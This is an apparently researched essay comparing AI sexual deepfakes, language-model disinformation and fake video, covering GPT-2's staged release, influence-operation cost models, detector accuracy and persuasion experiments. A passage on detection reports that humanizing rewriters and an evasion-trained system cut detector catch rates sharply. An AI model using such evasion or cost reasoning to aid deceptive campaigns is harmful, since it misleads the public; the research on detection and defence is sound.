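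Before AI could produce fake sexual images, people were already asking strangers on 4chan to make them with Photoshop, and the 2019 survey suggests that many people were making them. This demand can't explain the growth by itself, but it explains why so much of the new capacity was used for this kind of abuse.

Advertising and search probably did more than simple software to increase the number of makers. Simple undressing software existed in 2019, but most people had never heard of it. Graphika reported that the number of social media links advertising such services rose by more than 2,400 per cent in 2023. Ding and Suresh write that Google listed tools for making deepfakes at the top of its search results, and that Visa and Mastercard let makers charge for their work. Ding and colleagues (2026) identify 11 kinds of technology that support the abuse, including training data, app stores,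 search engines and payment processors.

Removing one of these supports seldom stops the trade for long. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite operators who switched to cryptocurrency after losing access to ordinary payments. Models are also hard to get rid of. Of the sexual models that 4chan users shared through one archive, 63 per cent had disappeared from their original site at least once, but people could still download them.

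No study has separated the effects of easier tools from those of advertising. Both were probably necessary, since companies couldn't sell a service that needs only one photo until the technology worked, and few teenagers would have found it without adverts and app stores.

### Why generated text has no close equivalent

Someone can use a language model to write an explicit story about a classmate, and sharing it around the school would be cruel. But anyone could already write such a story, and readers would still have to imagine her. A sexual deepfake immediately shows viewers her recognisable face on a naked body.

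Sexual deepfakes can cause harm even when they deceive no one. According to Ding and Suresh, many services stamp their images as fake, and viewers can often tell anyway. They quote a maker who thought women suffered no damage because they could simply say the picture was fake. In response, they cite a study in which people judged sexual deepfakes no less wrong when they were labeled as fictional.

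That study measured onlookers' opinions rather than victims' suffering. The best evidence about victims comes from interviews. In one set of 75 interviews, which covered real as well as fake images, people described isolation and broken relationships. Other victims have withdrawn from the internet for fear of more harassment.

A false news story or a fraudulent email, by contrast, usually does damage only if someone believes it. Labels, detectors and provenance records can help against those, but they do little for a woman whose classmates already know that the picture is fake. She needs the picture never to have been made, or at least every copy to be deleted.

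### What the law has achieved

In May 2025, the United States passed its main law on the subject, the Take It Down Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of someone without consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, the Act has also required platforms that host users' posts to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Hays Post (2026) reported that this duty covers deepfakes and copies of the same image, according to guidance from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces it.

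The FTC sent warning letters to a dozen websites in May 2026. In September, it published *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), a guide for victims when a site misses the removal deadline.

Platforms had a poor record of removing such images before the duty began. In an audit that Fontana and colleagues cite, researchers reported non-consensual sexual images to X, and three weeks later the company had removed none. When they made copyright complaints instead, it removed the images quickly.

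Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro tested whether the Act had discouraged people even before the removal duty began. The House of Representatives passed it on 28 April 2025, and the largest site for sexual deepfakes closed a week later, after losing a key service provider. The researchers then looked at three other forums. For each one, they estimated how many deepfake posts there would have been without these events by combining the other sexual categories on the same forum:

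estimated posts in week t = w₁·y₁(t) + w₂·y₂(t) + …

Here y₁(t) is the number of posts in the first comparison category that week, y₂(t) the number in the second, and so on. The weights w are zero or more, add up to 1, and make the estimate follow the deepfake category as closely as possible before the House vote.

From the vote until September 2025, one forum averaged 737 more deepfake posts a week than estimated, and 4chan's request board averaged 3,294 more. A third forum had 103 more in its AI category but no significant change in two related ones. Activity on the first forum had begun to climb in March, when duties under Britain's Online Safety Act took effect, and 4chan was offline for 11 days just before the vote. The study therefore can't show that the US Act caused the rise, but it found no sign that the Act or the deepfake site's closure had reduced overall activity. It ended eight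 months before platforms had to follow the 48-hour removal rule, so it doesn't show whether the rule works.

Britain has made it an offence to create a sexual deepfake or ask someone else to, South Korea punishes people who possess or watch one, and the European Union now bans systems that make them. Ding and colleagues reviewed 63 American state laws and found that several ban creating such images but don't make clear whether the "creator" is the user, the service or the model's developer.

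Minnesota went further and banned the technology for making fake nudes, and in July 2026 xAI sued to block the law. Mike Masnick of Techdirt, who thinks people should shun such apps, argued that the ban was far too broad and clearly unconstitutional. Any law of this kind has to distinguish an undressing service from a general image editor that someone can misuse.

In September 2026, Manhattan district attorney Alvin Bragg announced that his office had seized 12 websites that hosted sexual deepfakes, the largest such seizure so far.

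The American removal rule still depends on someone finding the image and asking a platform to take it down. This is more likely to happen for a celebrity, whose fakes spread widely. Cui and colleagues found that fakes of private people rarely left the thread where they first appeared, so the people in them may never learn they exist.

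## Did text generation ever have a skills barrier?

Anyone literate could already write a lie, so language models didn't give people a new ability in the way that one-photo face swappers did. They made it easier to write lies in large numbers, to write them fluently in a foreign language, and to tailor each one to its reader. Using a language model took some skill at first, but only for a few years.

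### What it cost to lie in bulk

Renée DiResta (2020), in *The Supply of Disinformation Will Soon Be Infinite*, describes Alice Donovan, a fake freelance journalist who began pitching articles to CounterPunch, a left-leaning American site, in 2016. Russian military intelligence had invented her, along with a Syrian news outlet and a staff of imaginary reporters. The agents published three or four stories a day under some of the reporters' names by copying from The New Yorker and other publications and reusing their own work. They also stole real people's photos for the profiles. DiResta, whose team at the Stanford Internet Observatory studied the operation, writes that such copying makes a campaign easy to unravel.

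In 2020 another Russian operation, PeaceData, tried to avoid these mistakes. It used AI-generated faces and hired American journalists who did not know whom they were working for. The journalists wrote original articles in native English, but some later gave interviews that revealed how the operation worked. With a language model, an operation can produce original, fluent articles without hiring writers who might expose it.

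### OpenAI holds back GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights trained on 8 million web pages. If a user typed the opening of an article, GPT-2 continued it, sometimes coherently for a page or more. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the misuses OpenAI feared: misleading news, impersonation, abusive or fake social media posts, and spam or phishing. The company wrote that the public would need to be more sceptical of text online, just as deepfakes called for more scepticism about images. It published only a much smaller version of the model at the time.

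OpenAI then released larger versions in stages while outside researchers tested them. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain of Politiwatch studied whether readers believed GPT-2's news stories. OpenAI reported in August 2019 that, in their first test, 72 per cent of one group found the generated articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real New York Times articles. However, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) notes that the researchers had kept only the most readable three or four of every 20 samples.

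Kreps and McCain then tested stories that no human had edited. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of three model sizes, all from the first sentence of a Times article about North Korea. A program then removed stray adverts. For each model, 200 people read one story each and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. The researchers combined the ratings into a score from 1 to 10.

| Released in 2019 | Weights | Credibility score |
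|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Not tested |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The difference between the two largest models was not statistically significant, and OpenAI cited the small gain as a reason to release the full model. The scores correspond to average ratings of about 2.7, 2.9 and 3.0 on the original four-point questions, so a model four times as large raised the average rating by less than a third of a point. Readers found even the weakest model's text fairly credible, although one complained that its story had the United States and North Korea fighting two nuclear wars. Others noticed errors but believed the story because it seemed plausible overall. Some suspected "fake news", but nobody said that a machine might have written it.

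### The skill GPT-2 did require

GPT-2 had a skills barrier. Users had to download and run the code and weights that OpenAI published. The model did not follow instructions, so they had to write an opening that led it towards the intended subject. They then had to discard the bad samples, which could contain mistakes such as fires burning under water. OpenAI estimated that GPT-2 produced reasonable text about half the time on familiar topics such as Brexit, and less often on technical ones.

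Getting the model to write consistently from one political position took further work. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained copies of GPT-2 on four kinds of extremist writing, and the output soon used the vocabulary and mostly kept to the ideology of the training texts. Text from one copy, trained on right-wing extremist writing, briefly attacked Christianity before returning to its theme.

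Solaiman and colleagues thought this difficulty was holding back casual misuse. They monitored online forums and found that people who talked about misusing GPT-2 showed little understanding of machine learning. They warned that an easy interface could change this and compared the risk to the deepfake app that had let unskilled people make face swaps. They acknowledged that they could not see what governments or organised criminals were doing.

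From May 2019, a website called TalkToTransformer let anyone try the medium-sized GPT-2, so people who only wanted a few paragraphs soon no longer had to run code. Better models and chat interfaces then removed most of the remaining skills barrier. ChatGPT, which OpenAI introduced in November 2022, accepted requests in ordinary language and let users ask for changes. Like the later video services, it let people use a model without training it or working with code.

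### Was it right to withhold the model?

Hugh Zhang, a researcher at Stanford, argued against OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019). He distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as deepfakes. Knowing about a bomb does not protect anyone from it, but a deceptive technology loses most of its power once the public knows what it can do. Stalin could erase his enemies from photographs because few people knew that photographs could be altered. Photoshop made such editing available to schoolchildren, and society survived because everyone had heard of it. Zhang therefore wanted OpenAI to publicise the technology and release the model, perhaps after a short delay. He also thought GPT-2 was too incoherent to be dangerous, noting that a unicorn in OpenAI's showcase story had four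 horns.

Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, replied in *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* (2019). He thought the comparison with Photoshop failed because people mostly communicate in words and use pictures to support them. Someone who distrusts photographs can still read the news, but it is hard to take part in public life while distrusting all writing. His main worry was astroturfing, or faking grassroots support. A campaign that had flooded a US regulator with comments against net neutrality was exposed because the comments used almost the same wording. A language model could write thousands of different comments, and none would need to be especially convincing because the deception would lie in how many people seemed to agree.

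Zhang was right that releasing GPT-2 would do little visible harm. When OpenAI published the full model in November 2019, it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Raterink (2021), in *Assessing the risks of language model "deepfakes" to democracy*, found that synthetic text had no impact on the 2020 American election. This doesn't show that public awareness prevented harm, since GPT-2 may not have been good enough to be worth using.

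Later evidence on awareness is less favourable to Zhang. *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which warnings about AI authorship did not significantly improve people's ability to recognise it, but did make them trust all the texts less. They became more sceptical, as Zhang predicted, but of honest writing too. DiResta gives the example of Donald Trump supporters who speculated that the genuine *Access Hollywood* recording of him was digitally generated. Awareness also does not help the targets of sexual deepfakes, which cause harm even when nobody is fooled.

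Zelikman predicted the form of misuse well. DiResta told the Columbia Journalism Review that the most common AI-run fake account on X is the "reply guy", which only echoes other people's posts. Enough of these accounts can make a view look more popular than it is. Zelikman also expected outsiders to reproduce GPT-2 within months, and by August 2019 OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had done so. Withholding the model could therefore delay outsiders only briefly.

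His argument was weaker on the accounts that fake comments need. Platforms limit how many accounts one person can create and look for groups of accounts that behave alike. AI as Normal Technology's *Is AI-generated disinformation a threat to democracy?* argues more generally that distribution has always been the main constraint and that generative AI only makes the writing easier. This fits the 2020 election, when verified political accounts and ordinary users spread most of the misleading claims.

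### Warnings about volume, and about video

After OpenAI introduced the much larger GPT-3 in June 2020, researchers worried more about the volume of text. DiResta expected GPT-3 to end the repeated phrasing that gave operations away, and Raterink quotes her fear that synthetic text could "stitch a blanket of pervasive lies". Kreps and McCain wrote in Brookings' *Taking GPT-2 head-to-head with the New York Times* that text generators might be a greater challenge than deepfake videos because people share so much text on social media and messaging apps.

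Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) tested GPT-3 on six disinformation tasks for *Truth, Lies, and Automation* (2021). The model needed little help to write many short messages on one theme, such as climate change denial. It did reasonably well at rewriting news articles to fit a different worldview, and a person working with it could, within minutes, write messages aimed at particular groups. CSET concluded that such models would help human propagandists write far more without replacing them all. Because GPT-3's writing blended in so well, CSET advised platforms to target the fake accounts instead of trying to determine who or what had written each message.

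Text still seemed the easier medium to misuse in 2024. Chenliang Xu, a computer scientist interviewed for the University of Rochester's *Are video deepfakes powerful enough to influence political discourse?*, said that a video generator has to produce moving pictures and sound and align them. At the time, OpenAI had previewed Sora but not released it. Xu was right about fully generated scenes, but talking heads were already easy to make. Axios had written in 2023 that making one took no specialised skill, and Brice (2024), in *Why a chief security officer spent $20 to create a deepfake*, reported on a security chief who made a video of his company's president as an evil AI from the future. Xu also expected celebrities to be the easiest targets because there is so much footage of them, but that difference largely disappeared once a deepfake could be made from one photo.

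### A simple cost model

The costs of text and video can be compared with one formula:

total cost = fixed cost + items × (generation + checking) ÷ share usable

The last term divides by the share usable because someone has to generate and check the failures as well.

The table is an illustration that combines real figures with assumptions. In *I created my own deepfake* (2019), Timothy B. Lee describes a face swap for which he spent $552 on rented computers. OpenAI estimated that half of GPT-2's samples were reasonable. A 15-second clip from Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash costs $1.04. Google's August 2026 price for text from Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite was $2.50 per million tokens (word fragments), or a quarter of a cent for an article of about 750 words. The table assumes that labour costs $30 an hour, that checking an item takes one minute, that getting GPT-2 running takes eight hours, and that 90 per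 cent of current text and 25 per cent of current video is usable.

| | Fixed cost | Generation | Checking | Share usable | One item | 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face swap, 2019 | $552 | – | – | – | $552 | $552,000 |
| GPT-2, 2019 | $240 | Almost nothing | $0.50 | 50% | $241 | $1,240 |
| Text, 2026 | $0 | $0.0025 | $0.50 | 90% | $0.56 | $558 |
| Video, 2026 | $0 | $1.04 | $0.50 | 25% | $6.16 | $6,160 |

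The face-swap row excludes Lee's time and assumes that each of the 1,000 videos shows a different pair of faces, which would need separate training. More clips of the same pair would have cost little extra. Newer tools removed the cost of training for each pair, and the price of a single video fell about ninetyfold.

When a person checks the output, current video costs about 11 times as much as current text. Checking accounts for nearly all the cost of text, so someone willing to post some bad articles can skip it and generate 1,000 for $2.50. A thousand unchecked video clips would cost $1,040, about 400 times as much, and under these assumptions three-quarters of them would be unusable. For anyone who checks everything before posting it, a cheaper video model would save a lot, but a cheaper text model would save almost nothing.

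Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, built a more careful version for propaganda posts. From reports on Russian operations, Musser took wages of $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and quotas of 5 to 25 posts an hour, which gave an average of 44 cents for a post written by hand. Running a language model costs so little by comparison that it saves money whenever

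α > 1/p

where α is how many times faster a person can check a post than write one, and p is the share of posts that are usable. If checking is five times as fast and half the posts are usable, each usable post takes two-fifths of the time it would take to write, a saving of 60 per cent. Musser tried values of α from 2 to 10 and found that a model generally pays off once about a quarter of its posts are usable. A very reliable model could cut the cost of writing by up to 70 per cent.

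By this calculation, GPT-2 may already have been worth using on familiar subjects. OpenAI saw no one doing so, which suggests that the cost of writing was not the main obstacle, at least for the people it could observe. The saving on each post is also small, because a human-written post cost only 44 cents, so it matters most to the largest operations. DiResta estimates that China's "50-cent party", the government's online commenters, produces 450 million comments a year. At 50 cents each, that would come to $225 million, though Musser notes research suggesting that most of the writers are salaried officials.

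### Can readers recognise generated text?

Most people can't recognise generated text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six experiments in which 4,600 people tried to tell AI-written self-descriptions from human ones and were right 50 to 52 per cent of the time. In other research, training raised accuracy only to about 55 per cent. People did somewhat better with video, usually scoring around 60 per cent in tests that used generated clips.

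Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies published in 2025 and 2026. People did clearly better than chance in all three results for voices and three of the seven for images, but only two of the 24 for text. The test was strict, however, because Ramos calculated the margins of error from the number of judges, even when each judge assessed many texts. A study with 20 judges therefore needed about 72 per cent accuracy to count as better than chance.

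One of the two successes for text came from a study of 21 women who chatted with either a person or a chatbot. Those who knew beforehand that their partner might be a chatbot identified their partner correctly 85 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for those who did not know. The study is tiny, but it suggests that a warning about a particular conversation can help more than knowing in general that chatbots exist.

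Experience with language models seems to help people most in recognizing AI-written text. *Beyond Detection* (2026) describes a test in which five people who regularly used language models for writing judged 300 articles. Their majority verdict was wrong only once, even though some of the AI articles had been rewritten to disguise them. Few readers of a social media post will have that much practice or look as closely.

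### Can software recognise it?

OpenAI built a detector for GPT-2 in 2019 that was right about 95 per cent of the time. The company thought this was too low to rely on and estimated that a working system would need at least 99.9 per cent. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) reports that later evaluations of the GPT-2 detector found much lower accuracy, and that OpenAI released newer detectors and then withdrew them. A 2023 study found that detectors wrongly flagged more than 60 per cent of English-test essays by non-native speakers as AI-generated.

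The best detectors are now far better. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave general-purpose AI models 36,427 documents, one at a time, and asked who had written each. Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97 per cent of the wholly AI-written texts, the same share as Pangram, a specialised commercial detector. It wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts in English, and Pangram flagged none. One of the researchers works for Pangram's maker. General-purpose models have improved quickly. On a smaller sample, GPT-4o, from 2024, averaged 55 per cent accuracy at judging who wrote the prose, and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 94 per cent.

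The video detectors described earlier would find about five of the 100 fakes among 10,000 clips and wrongly flag 495 real ones. Among 10,000 documents, 100 of them AI-written, a detector as good as Gemini 4 Carbon would find about 97 of the AI-written ones and wrongly flag one human-written document. So software is much better at spotting generated text than generated video, while ordinary readers are worse at it.

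However, the text in that test averaged about 750 words, and a fake comment may be only ten. OpenAI's 2019 detector needed about 70 words to pass 90 per cent accuracy, so Zelikman's worry about floods of short comments is still harder to answer than the worry about fake articles. Checking everything would also be expensive. Desai and colleagues put the cost of checking 1,000 documents with GPT-6.1 Sol at $27, about ten times the cost of generating them at the price in the cost model.

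Rewriting can still defeat detectors. *Evaluating the Performance of AI Text Detectors, Few-Shot and Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) ran 49 generated samples through a tool that makes text sound more human, and the share that the detector GPTZero caught fell from 94 to 52 per cent. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) cites a rewriting system, trained to evade detection, that cut the catch rate to 0.1 per cent. Neither test included the strongest current detectors, but Desai and colleagues found that even these judged the wording correctly only about 80 per cent of the time when a model had written up or polished a person's ideas. Two good detectors can also disagree. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), Pangram and GPTZero disagreed on 118 of 1,000 newspaper articles, and in 108 of those only Pangram flagged AI.

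Readers also learn less from a correct detection result on text than on video. A generated clip of a politician making a speech that never happened is false because it is generated, but a generated article may be entirely accurate. Pangram labelled 770 of 1,559 recent public peer reviews as AI-written, and presumably few of those reviewers were trying to deceive anyone about the science. A platform that removed all AI-written text would delete a lot of ordinary writing, and it would have missed Alice Donovan's articles because people wrote them.

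## Is a fake video believed more than the same claim in text?

A fair comparison of fake video and text presents the same claim in both forms and measures whether people believe the event happened and whether their opinions change. The two results can differ, since someone can be certain that a senator called for free public college and still think free college is a bad idea. Tests of whether people can spot generated material don't settle which medium is better for lying, because a reader may not realize that a machine wrote an article and still disbelieve it.

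Researchers answer both questions with randomised experiments, in which chance decides who watches the video, who reads the text and who sees neither, so that a clear difference in their later answers must come from what they saw. The effect size, d, expresses that difference as a fraction of the standard deviation, which measures how much people's answers vary anyway:

d = (average answer after video − average answer after text) ÷ standard deviation

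If answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.26 means that a random viewer would give a higher answer than a random reader about 57 times in 100. An effect of 0.08 means about 52 times in 100, and no effect means 50.

### What genuine video adds to a transcript

Some of the most precise evidence comes from Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues (2021), in *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text*. They ran two experiments with a total of 7,609 Americans. One used 48 political adverts on subjects such as climate change and the minimum wage, and the other used 24 popular YouTube clips about COVID-19. For each message, chance decided whether a person watched the clip, read a transcript that also described the important visuals, or saw nothing. People then rated how sure they were that the events had happened and how far they agreed with the message. The gains, in standard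 deviations, were:

| | Political adverts | COVID-19 clips |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that the event happened, video over text | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Agreement with the message, video over text | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Agreement with the message, text over nothing | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Willingness to share, video over text | 0.08 | 0.08 |

Watching a video made people noticeably more confident that the event had taken place than reading its transcript did, but it moved their opinions only slightly more. The video changed opinions roughly twice as much as the transcript, though both effects were small. Among the 72 messages, the largest gain in agreement was smaller than the smallest gain in belief. Wittenberg and colleagues thought the real gap in persuasion might be even narrower, because a transcript is a dull way to read an argument and a good article would probably persuade people more.

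Every clip in these experiments was genuine, so the figures measure what video adds when there are no signs of forgery for viewers to notice.

### Fake video against fake text

*Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* (Barari, Lucas and Munger, 2025) reports an experiment from autumn 2020 that used an invented scandal about Elizabeth Warren, who had recently run for the Democratic presidential nomination. The researchers made the deepfakes with industry partners and a professional actor. They showed 5,724 Americans a Facebook-like news feed containing real stories about the candidates. They randomly assigned each feed to include the scandal as a video, audio clip, written story or skit, to include an ordinary attack advert instead, or to have nothing added.

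The video deceived 42 per cent of the people who saw it, the audio 44 per cent and the text 42 per cent, according to WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*, an account from Lucas's university. If about 950 people saw each of the six versions of the feed, the margin of error on the difference between any two would be about 4.5 percentage points. The experiment could therefore have missed a small advantage for video, but not a large one. The deepfake made people like Warren less, but its effect was not significantly larger than that of the other fakes or even the attack advert.

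*Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* (Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2024) found that people were better at telling real political speeches from fake ones in video than in text. The study gave 501 people 32 speeches by Donald Trump and Joe Biden, half of them fabricated, in formats ranging from a bare transcript to a full video. People judged 57 per cent of the transcripts correctly, compared with 81 per cent of the audio clips and 86 per cent of the videos with sound. The fake words were hard to recognise on the page, but the voice and face helped people identify them.

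Groh and colleagues had told these participants that half the speeches were fake, which encouraged them to look for flaws. In a later experiment with 200 people, the researchers asked only what came to mind after each speech and counted the answers in which people expressed suspicion.

| Format | Fake speeches that raised suspicion | Real speeches that raised suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 7.3% | 4.8% |
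| Audio | 13.0% | 8.6% |
| Video with sound | 32.4% | 6% |

Without a prompt, viewers missed two-thirds of the fake videos and readers missed more than nine-tenths of the fake transcripts, so a forger who wanted to avoid suspicion would have done better with text.

These findings are compatible with those of Wittenberg and colleagues. A recording carries much more evidence than a transcript, which makes people more confident in a genuine video but also helps them detect a flawed fake. In the Warren experiment, people's tendency to trust video and the faults of a 2020 deepfake may have cancelled each other out.

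A fake can also leave people unsure without convincing them. Groh and colleagues cite a British experiment that used Jordan Peele's fake video of Obama, in which Obama appears to call Trump an insulting name. The researchers showed some of their 2,005 participants an excerpt of 4 or 26 seconds and others the full video, which reveals the trick. They then asked whether Obama had ever called Trump that name. About 15 per cent of those who saw the 4-second excerpt and 16 per cent of those who saw the 26-second one said yes, no more than the 17 per cent who did after the full video. However, 35 and 37 per cent said they didn't know, compared with 27.5 per cent after the full video.

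People who were unsure also trusted news on social media less, but the estimated effect was tiny, about 0.015 of a point on a four-point scale. This result has often been cited as evidence that deepfakes reduce trust. The experiment had no text version, so it doesn't show whether a written lie would have caused as much doubt.

### Why the results differ

Some early experiments found video and text equally credible, but Groh and colleagues cite one in which people found three false news stories more credible as videos than as text or audio. Several features of the experiments could explain the different results.

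The most obvious factor is the quality of the fakes. When Groh and colleagues used voice actors, people identified 83 per cent of the fake videos, but with synthetic voices they identified only 72 per cent. Convincing footage can also make a fake voice harder to detect. In another of their experiments, people recognised an actor's imitation of a president about 85 per cent of the time when they only heard it, and about 75 per cent of the time when it was paired with real footage of the president.

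The choice of speaker and message matters at least as much. In a second experiment, Barari and colleagues asked people to pick out the deepfakes from eight news clips. Only 21 per cent recognised a fake Hillary Clinton making an uncontroversial point about her opponent's tax plan, but 89 per cent recognised a fake Trump announcing his resignation. People most doubted the clips that were most likely to cause a scandal. Experimenters will therefore tend to find deepfakes weak if they pick an outrageous line, and convincing but harmless if they pick a dull one.

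Warnings also affect people's answers. Groh and colleagues showed some people an obvious deepfake at the start and others the same clip at the end. Seeing it first raised suspicion of real speeches by 6.3 points and of fake ones by 7.4 points, though the second increase could be due to chance. Asking participants whether a clip is real gives them a similar warning.

Finally, the experimenters largely controlled what people paid attention to. Wittenberg and colleagues kept only participants who could answer questions about what they had seen and heard in a test clip. That is a sensible way to measure a message's effect on someone who takes it in, but people on their phones skip most of what they are offered.

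### Do newer fakes do better?

The experiments from 2020 to 2023 used older software, such as DeepFaceLab and Wav2Lip in the study by Groh and colleagues. Today's generators leave far fewer flaws. If viewers recognized the earlier fakes mainly by their flaws, better fakes should be believed more than text, as genuine video already is.

More recent experiments give some support to the idea that people believe fake video more than text. For *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream*, Murphy, Ching and colleagues (2025) asked a first-year undergraduate to make the best political deepfakes he could with tools he found online, then tested them on 443 people in Ireland. According to Hedrih's *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* (2025), 6 per cent of people who read a fake scandal as text later remembered the event as real, compared with 14 per cent for audio or video and 25 per cent for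 a video made with a paid service.

The effect on voting intentions was much less consistent. In Hedrih's account, willingness to vote for Simon Harris, now Ireland's deputy prime minister, fell by 23 per cent after the paid-for video and by 31 per cent after audio alone, but Murphy and colleagues report a largest fall of 20 per cent in their own summary. Fakes of the opposition leader Mary Lou McDonald had no effect on voting intentions. Murphy and colleagues concluded that the deepfakes were not consistently more effective than text.

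Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, found a clearer advantage for video. In an experiment with 2,085 people, fake videos implying a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal damaged an innocent politician's reputation and made people less likely to say they would vote for him, while text-only fakes did not. But cheapfakes did as much damage as deepfakes. Where a suitable recording exists, a liar could already get much of the benefit of video with an ordinary editor. Generative tools mainly add the ability to make a fake when no such recording exists.

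Video may not need to be edited to mislead people. In a study of 982 Americans, Hameleers and van der Meer (2026, *Beyond textual disinformation*) compared textual and visual disinformation about the missing airliner MH370 and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Real footage with a false description could be more persuasive than AI-generated still images.

*Let's Get Reel*, a preregistered experiment published in September 2026, is the newest comparison. It presented a foreign-policy scenario as a fully AI-generated video, a long text, a long text with AI-generated pictures, or a short text. The video's effects were statistically indistinguishable from those of the long text and marginally weaker than those of the text with pictures, although the researchers had expected the video to stir the strongest emotions and shift opinions most. The video and both long texts did better than the short text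 on nearly every measure. Because the aim was to improve survey experiments, not to deceive anyone, the result bears on emotion and persuasion more than on belief.

It is uncertain whether generated video is now as believable as genuine video. In the educational-video experiment by Wegmann and colleagues, making both the picture and the narration synthetic lowered the message's credibility rating from 6.18 to 5.64, about half a standard deviation. By contrast, KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media* reports that at Utah Valley University almost 60 per cent of people who saw a deepfake called it real, while viewers recognised real videos as authentic only half the time.

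If the best fakes now match real footage, the figures from Wittenberg and colleagues suggest that people would believe a fake video about a quarter of a standard deviation more than the same claim in text, and that the video would change their opinions by about a tenth of a standard deviation more. This extrapolates from genuine clips. A direct test would present an invented event both as text and as a clip from one of the leading generators of late 2026, to people who don't expect a fake.

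### Harm to people whom viewers don't believe guilty

A fake can damage someone's reputation even if viewers think it is probably false. Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler (2025), in *Beyond Credibility*, showed 802 Austrians a social media post about Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. The post contained either a real video, the same video with a misleading caption, a cheapfake or a deepfake. People rated the deepfake and the cheapfake low in credibility, yet both left viewers with a false belief about her, and the deepfake also made them think worse of her.

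PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes a more recent experiment with a similar result. Viewers liked the politicians less after seeing deepfakes, even though many of them recognised the videos as fake. The effect had largely faded within a week. The researchers thought their clips, which showed extreme changes in a politician's rhetoric, had been easy to recognise as fake.

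The evidence on whether fact-checks repair the damage is mixed. Dan found that a journalist's fact-check greatly reduced the harm and sometimes removed it. In the experiment that PsyPost describes, fact-checks made people even less likely to believe the videos but did not improve the politicians' reputations. One possible reason for the difference is that fact-checks help most when people believed the fake to begin with. People who already disbelieved it may be left with an unpleasant association that further evidence of fakery doesn't address.

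### Winning attention in a feed

Most experiments give the video and the text the same chance of being noticed, but a social media feed does not. Wittenberg and colleagues raised this objection to their own results. If a clip makes more people stop scrolling, it can have a large total effect even though its effect on each viewer is small:

total effect = people reached × share who pay attention × effect on each

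In their experiment with adverts, text moved opinions by 0.07 standard deviations compared with seeing nothing, and video moved them by roughly 0.15. The video therefore has about twice the total effect if both get equal attention, and more than six times the effect if three times as many people stop for it. Video's advantage in attention could easily matter more than its advantage in persuasion, but the experiments described here don't measure how much more attention video gets. Barari and colleagues came closest with their simulated feed, but its users were taking a survey rather than passing the time.

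Evidence from real platforms is suggestive. During the 2016 American presidential campaign, tweets by Trump and Clinton got more likes and retweets when they contained pictures or video, though the campaigns may have saved their best material for those tweets. *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods* (Valenzuela and Herasimenka, 2026) reports that in March 2026 a former French ambassador to Israel shared an AI-generated clip of missiles falling on Tel Aviv, which tens of thousands of people watched. The same claim in text would have had to compete with every other rumour about the war. It's hard to say how much of the clip's reach came from the medium rather than the ambassador.

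### The liar's dividend

The liar's dividend works the opposite way, by making people doubt something true. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested it in five experiments with 15,287 American adults. They used real scandals in which four politicians, two from each party, had made insensitive or embarrassing remarks. Some people read a report of the remarks, and others watched the footage.

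The politician then either did not respond or claimed that the story was fake, in a statement that the researchers had written. One version of the statement emphasized how hard it is to know what is true any more. The other accused the politician's opponents of a smear and urged supporters to rally round. The table shows how much each version raised support for the politician compared with silence, in standard deviations.

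| Scandal and type of claim | February 2021 | November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Text, "nobody knows what is true" | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Text, "my opponents did this" | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Video, "nobody knows what is true" | No significant gain | No significant gain |
| Video, "my opponents did this" | No significant gain | 0.14 |

Falsely calling a written report fake worked well for politicians. In the 2021 experiment, 44 per cent of people said they would not support a politician who kept silent, compared with 32 to 34 per cent if the politician called the report fake. Opposition fell even among voters from the other party. The same lie worked against video in only one of four attempts, in 2022. Schiff and colleagues suggested that this exception might reflect heated partisan feeling just after an election, or wider awareness of deepfakes. The share of participants who had never heard of the technology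 had fallen from 22 to 8 per cent.

The gap between text and video may be partly due to wording. Politicians denied the written stories but called the footage a deepfake, which implies that someone made an effort to fabricate it. Some of the benefit politicians get from calling a story fake may also have little to do with misinformation. In a separate test using text, doing so gained them more support than apologising, but not significantly more than a plain denial.

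Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, found a liar's dividend for video as well. In early 2024, they showed 182 people in Germany, mostly students, genuine footage of one of two American politicians slurring their words in a speech, with an allegation that the politician was drunk. People who then read a claim that the video was a deepfake rated the politician's leadership 4.39 or 4.07 out of 7, depending on the politician, compared with 2.97 or 3.01 among those who read an apology. The claim also made people more likely to think someone had manipulated the footage.

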